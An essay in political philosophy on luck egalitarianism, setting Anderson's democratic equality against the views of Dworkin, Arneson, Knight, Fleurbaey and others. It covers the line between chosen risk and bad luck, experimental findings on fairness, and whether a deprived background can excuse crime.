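Her reason for taxing Ana to help Jonas is that the whole economy is a joint product, in which people doing routine work free others for more profitable tasks. Jonas's ordinary palate plays no part in it. Executives could not make so many deals if they had to answer their own phones. This is close to Rawls's appeal to cooperation, but she finds his difference principle too demanding, since it could require large sacrifices from people just above the bottom for tiny gains to those at the bottom.

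### The driver at the roadside

In Anderson's best-known objection to luck egalitarianism, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The paramedics learn that he was at fault and leave him to die. According to the strictest luck egalitarian, Eric Rakowski, justice does not entitle the driver to their help. Anderson adds that, on this view, if he survived but lost his sight, a post office could justly turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind.

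On the strict view, careful people can also have no claim to help if things go wrong. This applies to firefighters, who choose a dangerous job, and to full-time parents, who choose to earn little, even though other people rely on their work. It also applies to a mother who has had very bad luck and sensibly drops her insurance to buy food.

Knight, in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that none of the philosophers Anderson criticises proposes leaving the driver to die. Even Rakowski accepts that there may be good paternalistic reasons for compulsory insurance. Knight thinks that urgent need can override luck egalitarianism, and that society can pay carers because it benefits from their work.

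Anderson had objected that compulsory insurance of this kind amounts to telling citizens "they are too stupid to run their lives". Knight offers the less insulting reason that a humane society will treat the uninsured anyway, so it is fair to make everyone contribute in advance. This seems a good defence of compulsory insurance, though it relies on a duty to help that luck egalitarianism doesn't provide.

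Albertsen and Nielsen (2020) distinguish four complaints in cases like the driver's in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?* The simplest is that abandoning him feels wrong. Luck egalitarians can change the case so that the ambulance can save either the reckless driver or an innocent pedestrian, but not both, and many people will then think that fault matters.

Critics also object that the result is terrible for the driver, whatever he did. The philosopher Shlomi Segall answers by combining luck egalitarianism with a concern for basic needs. On his view, the driver's death might not be unjust, but other people would still have a strong moral reason to prevent it.

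Another objection is that death is a disproportionate penalty for a careless turn. People who make this objection accept that responsibility matters and dispute only the size of the penalty. The objection does not apply to a professional Russian roulette player who gets shot, because he suffers exactly what he risked. Luck egalitarians can reply that a suitable principle of stakes would keep the penalty in proportion.

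The complaint that Albertsen and Nielsen think luck egalitarians have not answered is that abandoning the driver contradicts their own reason for caring about equality:

1. Egalitarians believe that every person's life matters equally.
2. The state must therefore treat everyone with equal concern and respect.
3. Abandoning people in terrible circumstances fails to do this, even if they are at fault.
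4. Luck egalitarianism either allows the state to abandon them or helps them in disrespectful ways.

Segall's appeal to basic needs doesn't answer this argument, because on his view justice alone would still let the driver die. Luck egalitarians could deny the third premise, but Albertsen and Nielsen say that luck egalitarians rarely argue against it. They could also adopt a principle of stakes under which no one is ever abandoned. That seems the better course, and they need not give up much to take it, since they need a principle of stakes anyway. But ideas about equal respect would then limit what luck and choice can justify, which is a large part of what Anderson wanted.

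### Paying for the same mistake twice

Under a lifelong guarantee, other people must pay again if the driver recovers and crashes again. Knight argues that luck egalitarians need not keep subsidising people who repeatedly injure themselves through dangerous activity, and thinks most people would agree. Arneson (1999), in a comment on Anderson's article, calls the unconditional guarantee too strict because some people will fall below the threshold however much others spend, and some could reach it only at too great a cost to everyone else.

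Replying to her critics that December, Anderson (1999) accepted exceptions at the margins. She also gave conduct some weight. If an alcoholic keeps selling his medical supplies to buy drink, she wrote, the state may make further supplies conditional on his showing good faith, as long as he has a real chance of rehabilitation.

She controls costs mainly by limiting what the guarantee covers. Smokers get treatment for lung cancer but no compensation for their fear or lost enjoyment, so they still have good reason to stop. A cigarette tax can pay for the treatment in advance, and no doctor has to ask whose fault the cancer is. This works well for risks that come from a product the state can tax. Staying in bed is harder to tax, so if Eric needs help several times, hard-working people will probably pay for some of it.

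### Pity and shame

Anderson's second objection concerns the people whom luck egalitarians do want to help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends each of them a cheque and a letter explaining the payment. The letter to people without marketable skills tells them, "Your talents are too meager to command much market value". Another letter consoles people whom nobody wants to marry. Anderson thinks any self-respecting citizen would find these letters insulting, and that the board's reasons would be just as insulting if it kept them secret.

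Anderson distinguishes compassion from pity. Compassion responds to suffering, so the Red Cross helps wounded soldiers on both sides, including those who started the war. Pity involves a comparison, in which the onlooker thinks "she is worse off than me". Luck egalitarianism rests on comparisons and excludes people who are to blame for their condition, so Anderson concludes that it expresses pity.

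But a comparison need not be condescending. Sobel (1999), whom Knight quotes, thinks that people who share their good luck are more likely to think "there but for the grace of God go I". Knight adds that the state acts for everyone, including the people it compensates, and redistributes because it regards them all as equals. In her December reply, Anderson accepted that compensating people for misfortune is not insulting in itself. She still objected only when the misfortune is other people's low opinion of someone's qualities, as with ugliness, or when claimants must prove that they were not at fault.

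Knight would not compensate people for ugliness if the stigma did them more harm than the money did good. That solves the practical problem, but the theory would still count their looks as a reason to pay them, and Anderson objects to that reason itself.

The demand for proof is more troubling, because it affects ordinary welfare claims. The British philosopher Jonathan Wolff raised this problem in 1998. Suppose Jonas earns little and applies for help. Under a luck egalitarian scheme, he must show that he is unable to earn more, since he would have no claim if he just preferred an easy life. In a passage that Brouwer and Kloeg quote, Wolff says such a claimant must "make out a convincing case that one is a failure". Before applying, Jonas could let people think that he had never really tried, but he can no longer do so once he has to make that case.

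Separating people who can't earn more from people who won't may be fair and still humiliating, so Wolff's point doesn't show that the scheme is unfair. Anderson doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because she accepts that officials must sometimes check whether a person claiming disability benefits can work. But they would ask such questions less often under her system, since it would raise low wages regardless of why people earn them.

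### Officials who judge how people have lived

Applying luck egalitarianism strictly requires someone to decide what each person is responsible for. Anderson describes a soldier who started smoking in the army and now has lung cancer. Officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted, given the stress of combat, pressure from his friends and the advertising he saw, and whether he tried hard enough to quit later. She borrows Hayek's warning that people will lose the freedom to follow their own judgement if their rewards depend on what others think they should have done. She adds that judging people this way gives them a reason to present themselves as helpless.

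Arneson replies that governments can pursue his principle through rough rules, as he accepts for welfare policy. This largely answers the worry about prying officials. But Anderson also thinks it is disrespectful to judge people's responsibility, even accurately. She supports giving a liver to an alcoholic before a blameless hepatitis patient if the alcoholic would gain more years of life from it. Otherwise, she argues, dying people would have to compete to show who had lived better.

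In *What Is Egalitarianism?* (2003), Samuel Scheffler questions whether choice matters as much as luck egalitarians suppose, even when we can identify it. Most people don't believe that someone who makes a bad decision gives up every claim to help. Scheffler also stresses that choices have unchosen causes, but luck egalitarians can accept that point and hold people less responsible. His doubt about how much choice matters is harder to answer, because someone can be fully responsible for a mistake and still have a strong claim to help.

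### Counting both

One way to accept Scheffler's doubt is to let responsibility reduce a person's claim without cancelling it. Arneson calls his version responsibility-catering prioritarianism. On this view, helping someone matters more the greater the benefit to her, the worse off she is, and the less responsible she is for being badly off.

Arneson doesn't say how to combine these factors, but a simple version shows how they could work. Suppose a payment would do Ben or Eric 10 units of good, and benefits to Eric count for only 0.6 as much because he is partly responsible for his debt. Helping Ben is then worth 10 and helping Eric 6, so Ben comes first. But if Eric needs an operation worth 100 units to him, helping him is worth

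0.6 × 100 = 60,

and he comes first even though he is at fault. Extra weight for being worse off would strengthen his claim further.

To support the idea that responsibility matters in itself, Arneson imagines park rangers who can rescue only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who chose a dangerous route, or tourists who ignored warnings and then got drunk. The risk to the rangers and the expected number of lives saved are the same for each group. The park is about to close, so there are no future visitors to deter. Arneson thinks the children obviously have the strongest claim.

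Anderson would also save the children, but her reason is that adults have special duties to them. She would give priority to people who had obeyed the rules, and if there were enough rangers she would rescue everyone and fine the reckless afterwards. A better test of their disagreement would replace the children with adult walkers caught in the same blizzard, and suppose that the climbers broke no rule. Arneson would still favour the walkers. Anderson's answer gives no clear reason to favour them, although many people would probably agree with Arneson.

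Wolff's solution is to treat fairness and respect as separate values that egalitarians should weigh against each other when they conflict. Someone could also guarantee everyone Anderson's threshold and offset bad luck only above it. Anderson thinks Arneson's softer view is an improvement, but says it leaves open how far a reckless person may fall. She suggests that democratic equality could fill this gap, and sees some chance that the two sides will converge.

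### What still divides them

Luck egalitarians and Anderson still disagree about inequality among people who all have enough. Suppose Ana earns far more than Jonas because she has a better palate, and both live as respected citizens. Luck egalitarians think Jonas has a complaint, but Anderson doesn't think the gap alone gives him one. She says only envy could make her resent Bill Gates's fortune, provided the very rich do not buy elections or oppress anyone. Knight finds it implausible to ignore unchosen inequalities, including those between generations, once everyone has the minimum.

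Arneson illustrates the point with a tax policy that must favour either people far above the threshold or people just above it, and he thinks justice should favour the worse off. Anderson replies that she can also support progressive taxes, because the rich barely feel a higher rate and people should share the burden of paying for the state roughly equally. That is a reason to tax Ana more heavily, but it would apply equally if she had earned her palate.

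The two sides also disagree about why equal standing matters. For Arneson, a relationship is oppressive only if it makes people's lives go worse. Anderson replies with the example of the racially segregated schools that the US Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1954. Even if black pupils had been strong enough to come through unharmed, she says, segregation would have been wrong because it branded them as inferior. This is a strong reply to Arneson, though other luck egalitarians need not share his focus on wellbeing.

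Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen tests Anderson's view with an imaginary republic where everyone lives in equally harsh conditions and nobody looks down on anyone. A philanthropist offers a vaccine that would make people's lives much better. Most accept, but a small racial minority refuses for religious reasons, and the others come to look down on them. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that democratic equality would make it unjust for the majority to take the vaccine. Anderson could answer that the injustice is the contempt, so the majority may take the vaccine as long as they keep treating the minority as equals.

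## Where chosen risk ends and bad luck begins

Under Anderson's guarantee, officials would seldom need to ask how someone lost her money. Luck egalitarians do need to ask, and most of them rely on Dworkin's distinction between option luck, from risks that the person should have anticipated and could have declined, and brute luck. The distinction is easy to apply to casino losses and meteorite strikes. But most of the risks that decide how a business or career turns out are harder to classify, because people who work for a living have to take some risk and have only a limited choice about which.

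### Two bad fields

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a farmer chooses between two ways of growing a crop. One carries a 75 per cent chance that cold weather will destroy it, and the other a 70 per cent chance that a flood will. She picks the first, and the cold destroys the crop. By Dworkin's definition her loss looks like option luck, because she could have declined that risk. But the other method would have cut her risk of losing the crop by only 5 percentage points, about 7 per cent of the risk she ran, so it seems more natural to call the loss mostly brute luck. On the encyclopedia's account, luck is often a mixture of the two kinds, in proportions that depend on how far the person could have changed the expected value of the outcome.

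The 7 per cent is only an illustration, because other ways of measuring the mixture of choice and luck are just as easy to defend. Suppose the cold and the flood are independent. Even with the cold, the crop would have had a 30 per cent chance of surviving if she had made the other choice, so one could also say that 30 per cent of the loss was due to her choice. On both measures the loss is mostly brute luck, but the payments differ. If the crop was worth £20,000 and the government compensates her for the part due to brute luck, it owes her about £18,700 on the first measure and £14,000 on the second.

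The idea of a mixture helps with Ben, who chose the street that the city closed. If every street in the city was about equally likely to close, his choice made almost no difference to his risk, and it would be strange to hold the closure against him. If the council had published its plans and he took the lease because it was cheap, his risk came almost entirely from his choice.

It also helps with a case that Knight (2021) uses against Dworkin in *An Argument for All-Luck Egalitarianism*. Steve became a steelworker twenty years ago, knowing he might well lose his job one day, and now his plant is about to close. Knight thinks Dworkin's followers have no reason to help Steve, since he accepted a risk he could have declined. But Knight adds that the other jobs open to Steve had broadly similar risks and rewards. This puts Steve in much the same position as the farmer, so a follower of Dworkin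 who accepts mixtures can justify helping him.

Dworkin conceded that the difference between the two kinds of luck may be a matter of degree. Knight argues that Dworkin makes no use of this concession, since he goes on to sort cancer patients into those who had brute bad luck and heavy smokers who may have lost a gamble. Any such sorting needs a cut-off. Suppose that officials count an accident as foreseeable when its chance is above 0.00049. Megan goes outside when the chance of a meteorite strike is exactly 0.00049, and Melissa when it is 0.0005. Meteorites injure them equally. Megan gets full compensation and Melissa gets none, though they ran almost the same risk.

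### Risks that people ought to take

Even when a risk is entirely avoidable, it can seem wrong to leave someone to bear the result. The encyclopedia describes a man who can save someone from a burning house but will probably suffer moderate burns. Suppose he therefore has a duty to go in, and that he was already worse off than the person inside. He saves the person but is burned and needs expensive treatment. His burns are bad option luck by Dworkin's definition, because he anticipated the risk and could have stayed outside. Yet it is hard to believe that this makes the extra inequality fair. The same seems true if the fire was so dangerous that he had no duty to go in.

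In another case, two farmers would both benefit from a ditch between their fields. Each can spend £600 on digging, and every £600 spent is worth £400 to each of them. If both dig, each gains £800 for £600 and ends up £200 ahead. If only one digs, she ends up £200 behind and the other £400 ahead. Each farmer is £200 better off not digging, whatever the other does, but both do better if both dig than if neither does. This is called a prisoner's dilemma. One farmer digs anyway because she does not want to take advantage of her neighbour, but the neighbour does not dig. She knew this might happen, so by Dworkin's definition her loss is a gamble that failed. Yet the £600 gap between them exists because her neighbour exploited her decency.

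Both losers could have declined the risk in the sense that nothing physically prevented them, but the important question seems to be whether anyone could fairly have expected them to. Dworkin's definition doesn't mention fair expectations, and anyone who adds them needs a way to decide which expectations are fair.

### Gambles that it would be foolish to refuse

Knight reaches the same difficulty through a gamble that Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen devised. Put in pounds, the choice is between £100 for certain and a bet with a 95 per cent chance of £200 and a 5 per cent chance of £100. Betting cannot leave anyone worse off than taking the certain £100. Two people bet, and one gets £200 and the other £100.

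Dworkin gave two reasons for leaving the results of gambles alone, but Knight shows that neither applies here. The first was that winners took risks that other people declined, but these two people made the same choice. The second was that gamblers prefer a risky life and would lose it if they had to share their winnings. But even the most timid person would take this bet, so taking it doesn't show that someone likes risk. The loser can complain that she has half as much as the winner for doing what any sensible person would have done.

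An obvious repair is to compensate people who lose a bet that could not have left them worse off than refusing. But if the certain sum is £100.01, a bettor can end up a penny behind and get no compensation, though refusing would be almost as foolish as before. Shlomi Segall avoids this problem by proposing that it is unjust for people to be worse off because of outcomes that it would have been unreasonable to expect them to avoid. The burned rescuer and the exploited farmer would presumably have a claim too. The proposal depends heavily on the word "unreasonable", which Segall admits is ambiguous.

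Lippert-Rasmussen's own distinction concerns the gambler's attitude. The bet is worth £195 on average, since

0.95 × £200 + 0.05 × £100 = £195.

Some people would rather have £195 for certain than make the bet, and others enjoy the risk. One could compensate only the first group for losing. Knight objects that if a reluctant bettor loses and a keen one wins, the loser has a claim to compensation and the winner has a claim to keep everything, so it is unclear who should pay. In a large population, the reluctant bettors could insure one another without involving the keen ones. Knight answers that their wins and losses would never balance exactly, but an error of a few pence seems tolerable. A worse problem is that anyone who loses has a reason to say they never liked risk.

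### When no option is safe

Martin Sandbu proposed a way to handle choices like the farmer's, in which every option carries risk. A casino gambler could have kept her money, which gives a safe result to compare her losses with, but the farmer has no safe option. Sandbu therefore uses the least risky option as the baseline. Roughly, the risk a person would have faced even with that option is brute luck, and only the risk she adds by choosing something else is option luck. For the farmer, 70 of the 75 points are brute luck. Sandbu's proposal would require more redistribution than Dworkin's view, but less than some of Dworkin's other critics want.

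The answer then depends on which options count. The farmer could also have given up the land and taken a job in a warehouse, where frost would not have hurt her. If that option counts, the least risky option is nearly safe, and the whole loss becomes option luck again. For a cyclist knocked down by a car, the safest option was probably to stay at home. Sandbu saw that the distinction needs a prior theory of which sets of options are reasonable. Such a theory can't come from the ideal of equality, which concerns how people's shares compare, not whether a farmer should have to become a warehouse worker.

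Knight reports that Sandbu considered two plausible theories of when people have to avoid a risk. On the first, nobody has to avoid a risk if doing so would push them below a decent minimum. If the warehouse pays £9,000 and a decent life costs £12,000, the job doesn't count as an option. The second compares gains and losses, so nobody has to avoid a small risk if doing so would mean a huge loss. Both seem sensible, but someone who trusts the first enough to decide whose losses are bad luck has a strong reason to guarantee everyone the minimum directly. Similarly, someone who cares about waste could simply aim for the greatest total benefit. In Sandbu's words, "it seems inconsistent not to introduce this principle directly". A separate principle of equality might then make little difference.

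This shows that "compensate for bad luck and leave choices alone" is incomplete as a rule, because it can't be applied until someone has decided what people may be expected to do. The charge of inconsistency is less convincing. A court can judge a driver by a standard of reasonable care without using that standard to divide an estate, and an egalitarian could likewise use a standard of reasonable choice for one purpose only. She would have to explain why it matters there and not elsewhere.

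### Smokers who stay healthy

Two women smoke twenty cigarettes a day for thirty years, and only one of them gets lung cancer. Her smoking helps explain why she is worse off than a woman who never smoked, but not why she is worse off than the other smoker, who smoked just as much. So whether her disadvantage reflects her choice depends on whom we compare her with. Some smokers are also more likely to develop cancer because of their genes, which they didn't choose, so the two women may not have run the same risk.

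Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, describes a solution that the British economist Julian Le Grand accepted, which is to make smokers as a group bear the average cost of smoking. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 smokers need treatment costing £40,000, and so do 10 of every 1,000 non-smokers. A smoker's share is

(150 × £40,000) ÷ 1,000 = £6,000,

and a non-smoker's share is £400. Each smoker therefore pays £5,600 for her choice, whether or not she falls ill. Anderson's cigarette tax would work similarly.

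Dworkin contrasts the heavy smoker with someone who develops cancer in the course of a normal life. But normal life includes sunbathing, driving to work and giving birth, which all carry foreseeable risks that people could decline. Officials who treat the sick smoker as a failed gambler but a woman injured in childbirth as unlucky have probably decided that having children is a better reason to take a risk than enjoying cigarettes. That is a judgement about how to live, though many people would agree with it.

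Bognar's *Catering for Responsibility* (2018) generalises this criticism, arguing that the distinction between brute and option luck can't specify which outcomes people should be held responsible for, and that luck egalitarians tend to fall back on rough intuitions. This exposes them to what he calls the neutrality objection, that a state which pays compensation on the basis of such intuitions takes sides about which ways of life are reasonable. Segall's proposal seems especially vulnerable, because officials would have to tell some claimants that they had fallen short of what society could reasonably expect. Le Grand's arrangement requires an estimate of what smoking costs on average, but no judgement about whether smoking is reasonable.

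### Four rules for one investment

An example from Fleurbaey, given here in pounds, lets us compare the main answers. A government shares out inheritances so that everyone starts with £20,000. Cautious people keep the money. Others invest it, and three quarters of them double it while the rest lose everything, so investors end up with £30,000 on average. The table shows what each rule would leave people with if the lucky investors pay for any help to the unlucky ones and the floor is £12,000.

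| Rule | Lucky investor | Unlucky investor | Cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the result stand (Dworkin) | £40,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| Permit pooling (Vallentyne) | £40,000 or £30,000 | £0 or £30,000 | £20,000 |
| Guarantee a floor (Fleurbaey) | £36,000 | £12,000 | £20,000 |
| Treat all luck alike (Knight) | £30,000 | £30,000 | £20,000 |

Dworkin lets the result stand because the investors chose a risky life, while cautious people give up the chance to double their money in exchange for a safer one. Fleurbaey replies that hardly anyone likes losing, even among people who like gambling. We can respect an unlucky investor's taste for risk without supposing that she wanted to end up with nothing. He accepts that a few people enjoy risk so much that they are glad to have gambled even after they lose. Pooling would spoil what they enjoy, so his approach leaves room for them to take such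 risks.

Vallentyne thinks justice requires that people start with equally good prospects, but doesn't require cancelling the effects of luck afterwards. If two people face the same risk of malaria and have equally good opportunities, the one who catches it has no claim to compensation. The investors all had the same prospects, so the government may let their losses stand. It may also announce in advance that it will pool the results, since everyone's prospects will then be equal too. It must do so only if pooling makes people's initial opportunities more valuable. Someone who hates risk might value the investment at no more than £18,000 and so keep her £20,000. With pooling, she could invest and be sure of £30,000. Pooling makes things worse for someone who loves risk and would pay £32,000 for the same gamble.

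Brian Barry raised a problem for any view that looks only at starting prospects. A caste society could assign babies to castes by a fair lottery. Everyone would then start with the same prospects, but the society would hardly be just, and the lottery probably would not improve it at all.

Fleurbaey argues for a guaranteed minimum using the example of a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet to feel the wind in his hair, crashes and needs a very costly operation. One reason to help him is that he has fallen below the threshold of a decent life. Dworkin's defenders call such help charity. They say it is unfair for someone who preferred to ride without a helmet or insurance to impose the costs of that choice on others. Vallentyne's supporters could answer that nobody can complain of unfairness if the state announced the aid scheme before anyone got on a motorcycle.

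The other reason to help is that he was unlucky, since with even a little luck nothing would have happened to him. If this is a good reason, it supports more than a floor. Fleurbaey holds that nobody should ever be responsible for being lucky or unlucky. He asks us to imagine an observer who has the right principles and already knows how every investment will turn out. She would judge the distribution by its results, because for her there are no chances. We don't know who will lose, but we know that a quarter of the investors will, and Fleurbaey thinks this is enough for us to judge as she would. The example of the coach who picked her best shooter points the other way, since someone who knew that the shot would miss could still say that the coach chose well. But Fleurbaey could accept that the unlucky investor chose well and still deny that this is a reason to leave her with nothing.

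One of the two standards he recommends still gives Dworkin's result. It compares people by what they would have if they had behaved like the most cautious among them. All the investors could have had £20,000, so none has a claim to compensation. If even the cautious were at risk, everyone would receive the payment that the cautious need, and people who took more risk would bear any further loss themselves. This is close to Sandbu's treatment of the farmer. The other standard makes people with the same attitude to risk equally well off, so each investor ends up with £30,000.

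Knight defends the £30,000 outright. Segall gave this position its name, all-luck egalitarianism, but, as Knight notes, he doesn't hold it. For Knight, the luck in a choice is its actual outcome minus its expected outcome, and justice should cancel that difference whether or not the person could have declined the risk. The farmer who chose the 75 per cent risk would get the average value of her choice,

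0.25 × £20,000 = £5,000,

and one who chose the 70 per cent risk would get £6,000. Choosing badly costs £1,000, whatever the weather does.

Knight's rule fits some intuitions better than Dworkin's does. Stephanie loses her home after buying shares in solid companies, which carried a 1 per cent chance of that loss. Fiona loses hers after setting fire to it, which carried a 99 per cent chance. Dworkin's rule compensates neither, while Knight's gives Stephanie back nearly everything and Fiona almost nothing. Choices can still justify inequality under Knight's rule. If an inventor works on something that will probably succeed while her equally able twin settles for a safe £100, the inventor is due more than her twin even if the invention fails. Knight argues that this rewards ambition more faithfully than Dworkin's rule, under which someone can save, invest and work hard and still end up poorer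 than a spendthrift.

The standard objection to all-luck egalitarianism, which Arneson has pressed, is that people who play a game of pure chance for high stakes have no complaint when they lose. Knight answers that we feel this because gambling and enterprise make people's lives go better, which is a reason to allow the inequality but doesn't show that it is fair. This is plausible for investors, whose risks often benefit others, but less so for two friends who bet a month's wages on a coin toss, because the money only changes hands. Cohen's distinction between what is just and what is legitimate may be a better answer for that case. An outcome is legitimate if nobody has a just grievance against it. An all-luck egalitarian can say that the friends' inequality is unjust, but that neither can complain because both agreed to the bet, and that the state should leave them alone. Dworkin's view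 would have the same result in practice.

It is also hard to find out what people could have expected. Insurers know roughly how many smokers fall ill, but nobody has similar figures for a baker with Ana's palate on Ana's street. Under Knight's rule, Ana and Ben should have the same income because they made the same choice with the same prospects, but we know their prospects were the same only because that is part of the story.

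### Whether chosen risks add blame

Otsuka applies the distinction to blame as well as money. On his view, a bad result can make someone more blameworthy if it was option luck but not if it was brute luck. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian can deserve more blame than one who doesn't, because she could have avoided the risk of that extra blame by taking a taxi. Luck still makes the difference between the two drivers, but only because both chose to drive drunk. This seems a natural middle position between the view that results never affect blame and the view that they always can.

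Otsuka's view inherits the problems of the distinction between chosen risk and bad luck. Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, also chose to drive. He must have known that careful drivers sometimes kill people, and he could have taken an office job. To excuse him but not a drunk driver, Otsuka's supporters have to say that careful driving is a reasonable risk and drunk driving is not. If they treat luck as a mixture of the two kinds, they can add that the drunk driver could have avoided nearly all of his risk, while the lorry driver could hardly have reduced his without staying off the road.

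Opponents can also ask why blame should work like a bet. A gambler who loses owes money because she accepted the terms of the bet. The drunk driver accepted a risk of killing someone, but it is less obvious that she accepted a rule under which a death makes her more blameworthy. Zimmerman or Enoch would say there is no such rule, and that the driver who kills someone and the driver who doesn't both deserve the blame that fits the risk they took.

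### How people divide money after a gamble

Experiments with real money have tested where people draw the line between chosen risk and bad luck. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) reports what they believed to be the first experiment on fairness and risk-taking. It tested whether people judge a division by the opportunities everyone had before the risks, as Vallentyne does, or by the results, as Fleurbaey does. Many participants looked only at opportunities and saw nothing to correct, but most favoured some redistribution once the results were known. Many also distinguished between inequalities that came from luck and those that came from different choices. The findings held both for participants with their own money at stake and for impartial spectators, so self-interest doesn't seem to explain them.

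This suggests that many people would agree with Dworkin about the investors, but that most would take something from the lucky ones and give it to the unlucky ones. People often seem to share more between those who took the same gamble than between a gambler and someone who played safe, which is roughly what Knight and Le Grand recommend.

In the laboratory experiments of Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen (2015), reported in *Luck, choice and responsibility*, spectators could move money between two people who had faced two independent kinds of luck. The two people could control their exposure to one kind but not to the other. Some spectators removed every inequality and some removed none, as one would expect from simple theories of fairness. Many others decided whether to compensate a person for the uncontrollable risk by looking at what she had chosen about the controllable one. It is as if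 neighbours refused to help a farmer after a lightning strike because she had once bought lottery tickets. Mollerstrom and colleagues point out that no fairness view in the earlier literature accounted for this rule. Dworkin's view certainly does not, since it treats the uncontrollable loss as brute luck whatever the person chose about the other risk.

People also seem to give weight to choices that were hardly choices at all. *Choice and personal responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2014) sets out two minimal conditions for a choice to matter morally. The person must be causally responsible for the result, and she must have had an acceptable alternative. Calling heads or tails on a fair coin is a nominal choice, which seems to fail the first condition because neither call improves the odds. Having to take a risk or accept almost nothing is a forced choice, which fails the second.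 In a large experiment described in a 2018 version of the paper, spectators dividing money between two workers accepted more inequality when the workers had made nominal or forced choices than when the same inequality came from pure luck.

The mere fact that someone chose appears to affect people's judgements, even when the choice could make no difference. Many people would therefore probably hold the farmer's choice between a 75 and a 70 per cent risk against her, although it was close to a forced one. They wouldn't necessarily be right, and this effect makes intuitions about such cases weaker evidence for Dworkin's line. Knight traces the same intuitions to a concern for people's welfare, but the experiments suggest that people are reacting to the mere fact that a choice was made.

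The habit could matter a good deal outside the laboratory. Suppose Farid leaves school at seventeen and, ten years later, loses his warehouse job when a fire destroys the building. Leaving school did not cause the fire, and a colleague who stayed on and got excellent exam results would have lost the same job. If voters judge as many of these spectators did, they will be less willing to help Farid than to help that colleague.

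## Whether effort can be separated from talent and upbringing

People who hold Farid's decision to leave school against him usually assume it came from him, not his surroundings. Most luck egalitarians need a similar assumption, since they want people to bear the results of how hard they try. But if upbringing and talent affect how hard people try, some of what looks like effort is luck.

### How much a background settles

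On the strongest version of social determinism, anyone who grew up as Farid did would have left school. On a more careful version, background determines what people do only together with other things they did not choose, such as their genes and the friends they happened to make. On the weakest version, some backgrounds only make good choices harder or less attractive. Aljawabra (2025) gives an account of this weakest kind in *Rational Deviance*. Young people who keep getting the message that their prospects are poor may adapt by giving up on school, and antisocial behaviour is more likely in deprived places but not inevitable.

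The usual objection is that most people from a bad background behave well. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pupils at Farid's school leave at seventeen, against 10 of every 100 at Isla's, and that the pupils are otherwise alike. Forty of every 100 stay at Farid's school, so the strongest claim, that the school alone determines what its pupils do, is false. But the school still makes a large difference. If everyone who would stay at Farid's school would also stay at Isla's, then 50 of the 60 leavers would have stayed at Isla's.

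We can also learn little from the 40 who stayed about whether any particular leaver could have stayed. He may have differed from them in temperament or in what was happening at home. A skeptic will say that some such unchosen difference always explains who leaves, while a libertarian about free will may say that some leavers differed only in what they decided. The school's figures fit both views, and they do not show which 10 leavers would have left anyway.

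### Deprivation as a legal excuse

American lawyers have argued since the 1970s over whether severe deprivation should excuse crime. *Rotten Social Background* (Delgado, 1985) describes the case that began the argument, *United States v. Alexander* (1973). A young man in a tavern shot and killed a marine who had insulted him in racist terms. The defence said that a childhood of poverty, neglect and racism had led him to act on an irresistible impulse. A psychiatrist testified that his background had impaired his self-control, but would not call him insane. The judge told the jury to disregard the testimony about his background and consider only whether his mental condition met the legal test of insanity. The jury found him sane, and he was sentenced to twenty years to life.

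The appeal court upheld the verdict, but one of its judges, David Bazelon, thought the jury should have been free to consider the testimony. He later argued that a society may punish an offender only if his mental and emotional controls were intact and the society had treated him well enough to be entitled to condemn him. Only the first condition concerns whether the act was fully his own. A man in complete control of himself could still question whether a society that had neglected him had the right to judge him.

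The law professor Stephen Morse replied that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, but that a bad one rarely removes choice altogether. He accepted that poverty and crime go together but denied that poverty causes crime, because some poor people obey the law and some rich people break it. Those exceptions don't show that poverty isn't a cause, any more than the 40 pupils who stayed show that Farid's school made no difference. Morse doesn't need to deny that poverty is a cause, though. He calls severe deprivation a tragedy, but argues in *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)* (2011) that even a powerful predisposing cause should not in itself excuse a crime.

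Delgado quotes the criminologist Norval Morris, who wrote that a bad social background is statistically more likely to lead to crime than psychosis is. If causes excused people in proportion to how strongly they predicted crime, a bad background would excuse more than psychosis does. The insanity defence instead depends on whether an illness prevented the defendant from understanding or controlling what he was doing. This is close to the compatibilist test of whether someone could recognise and act on reasons. By that test, a deprived childhood excuses only if it did similar damage. It sometimes may, since Open Casebook's *Environmental Deprivation and Psychological Injury* mentions research indicating that poor, unstable and violent surroundings can affect moral judgement and self-control. But the excuse would then be the damage rather than the deprivation, so someone with the same damage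 from a rich and violent family could claim it too.

Brainwashing is harder to fit into this picture, because its victims can often reason and plan well. Delgado had earlier proposed a defence for people whose captors indoctrinate them into crime, arguing that the criminal intent is not really their own. Joshua Dressler objected that the same reasoning would excuse almost anyone, particularly someone whose deprived neighbourhood had narrowed his choices. Delgado agreed about the neighbourhood, but thought it a reason to take deprivation more seriously. A brainwashed adult had a character before his captors changed it, so it makes sense to say that the crime was not his. But a child whose surroundings formed him from birth has no earlier character, which makes it easier to regard his crimes as his own, although he had even less chance to resist.

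### Robert Harris

The philosopher Gary Watson considered these questions together in his 1987 essay *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil*, using the case of the murderer Robert Harris. In 1978 Harris and his brother kidnapped two teenage boys in California because they wanted a car for a bank robbery. Harris promised not to hurt the boys, then shot them both. Afterwards he laughed about it and ate one of their hamburgers.

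Agule recounts in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers* that Harris was born months early after his father attacked his pregnant mother. His father beat him with a cane, and would load a gun and tell him to run. His mother abandoned him when he was 14. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons, where he was raped several times. Watson described his own reaction to the whole story as "ambivalence".

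Watson was partly challenging P. F. Strawson's theory that holding people responsible means treating them as members of a moral community, with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Watson suggested that blame also addresses a moral demand to someone, which seems to make sense only if he can understand it. Harris may have been too far outside the moral community for that. The theory would then excuse people for being extremely evil, an objection that Michael McKenna answers in *The limits of evil and the role of moral address* (1998). Yet the cruelty of Harris's crimes doesn't make most people less angry at him, though hearing about his childhood may.

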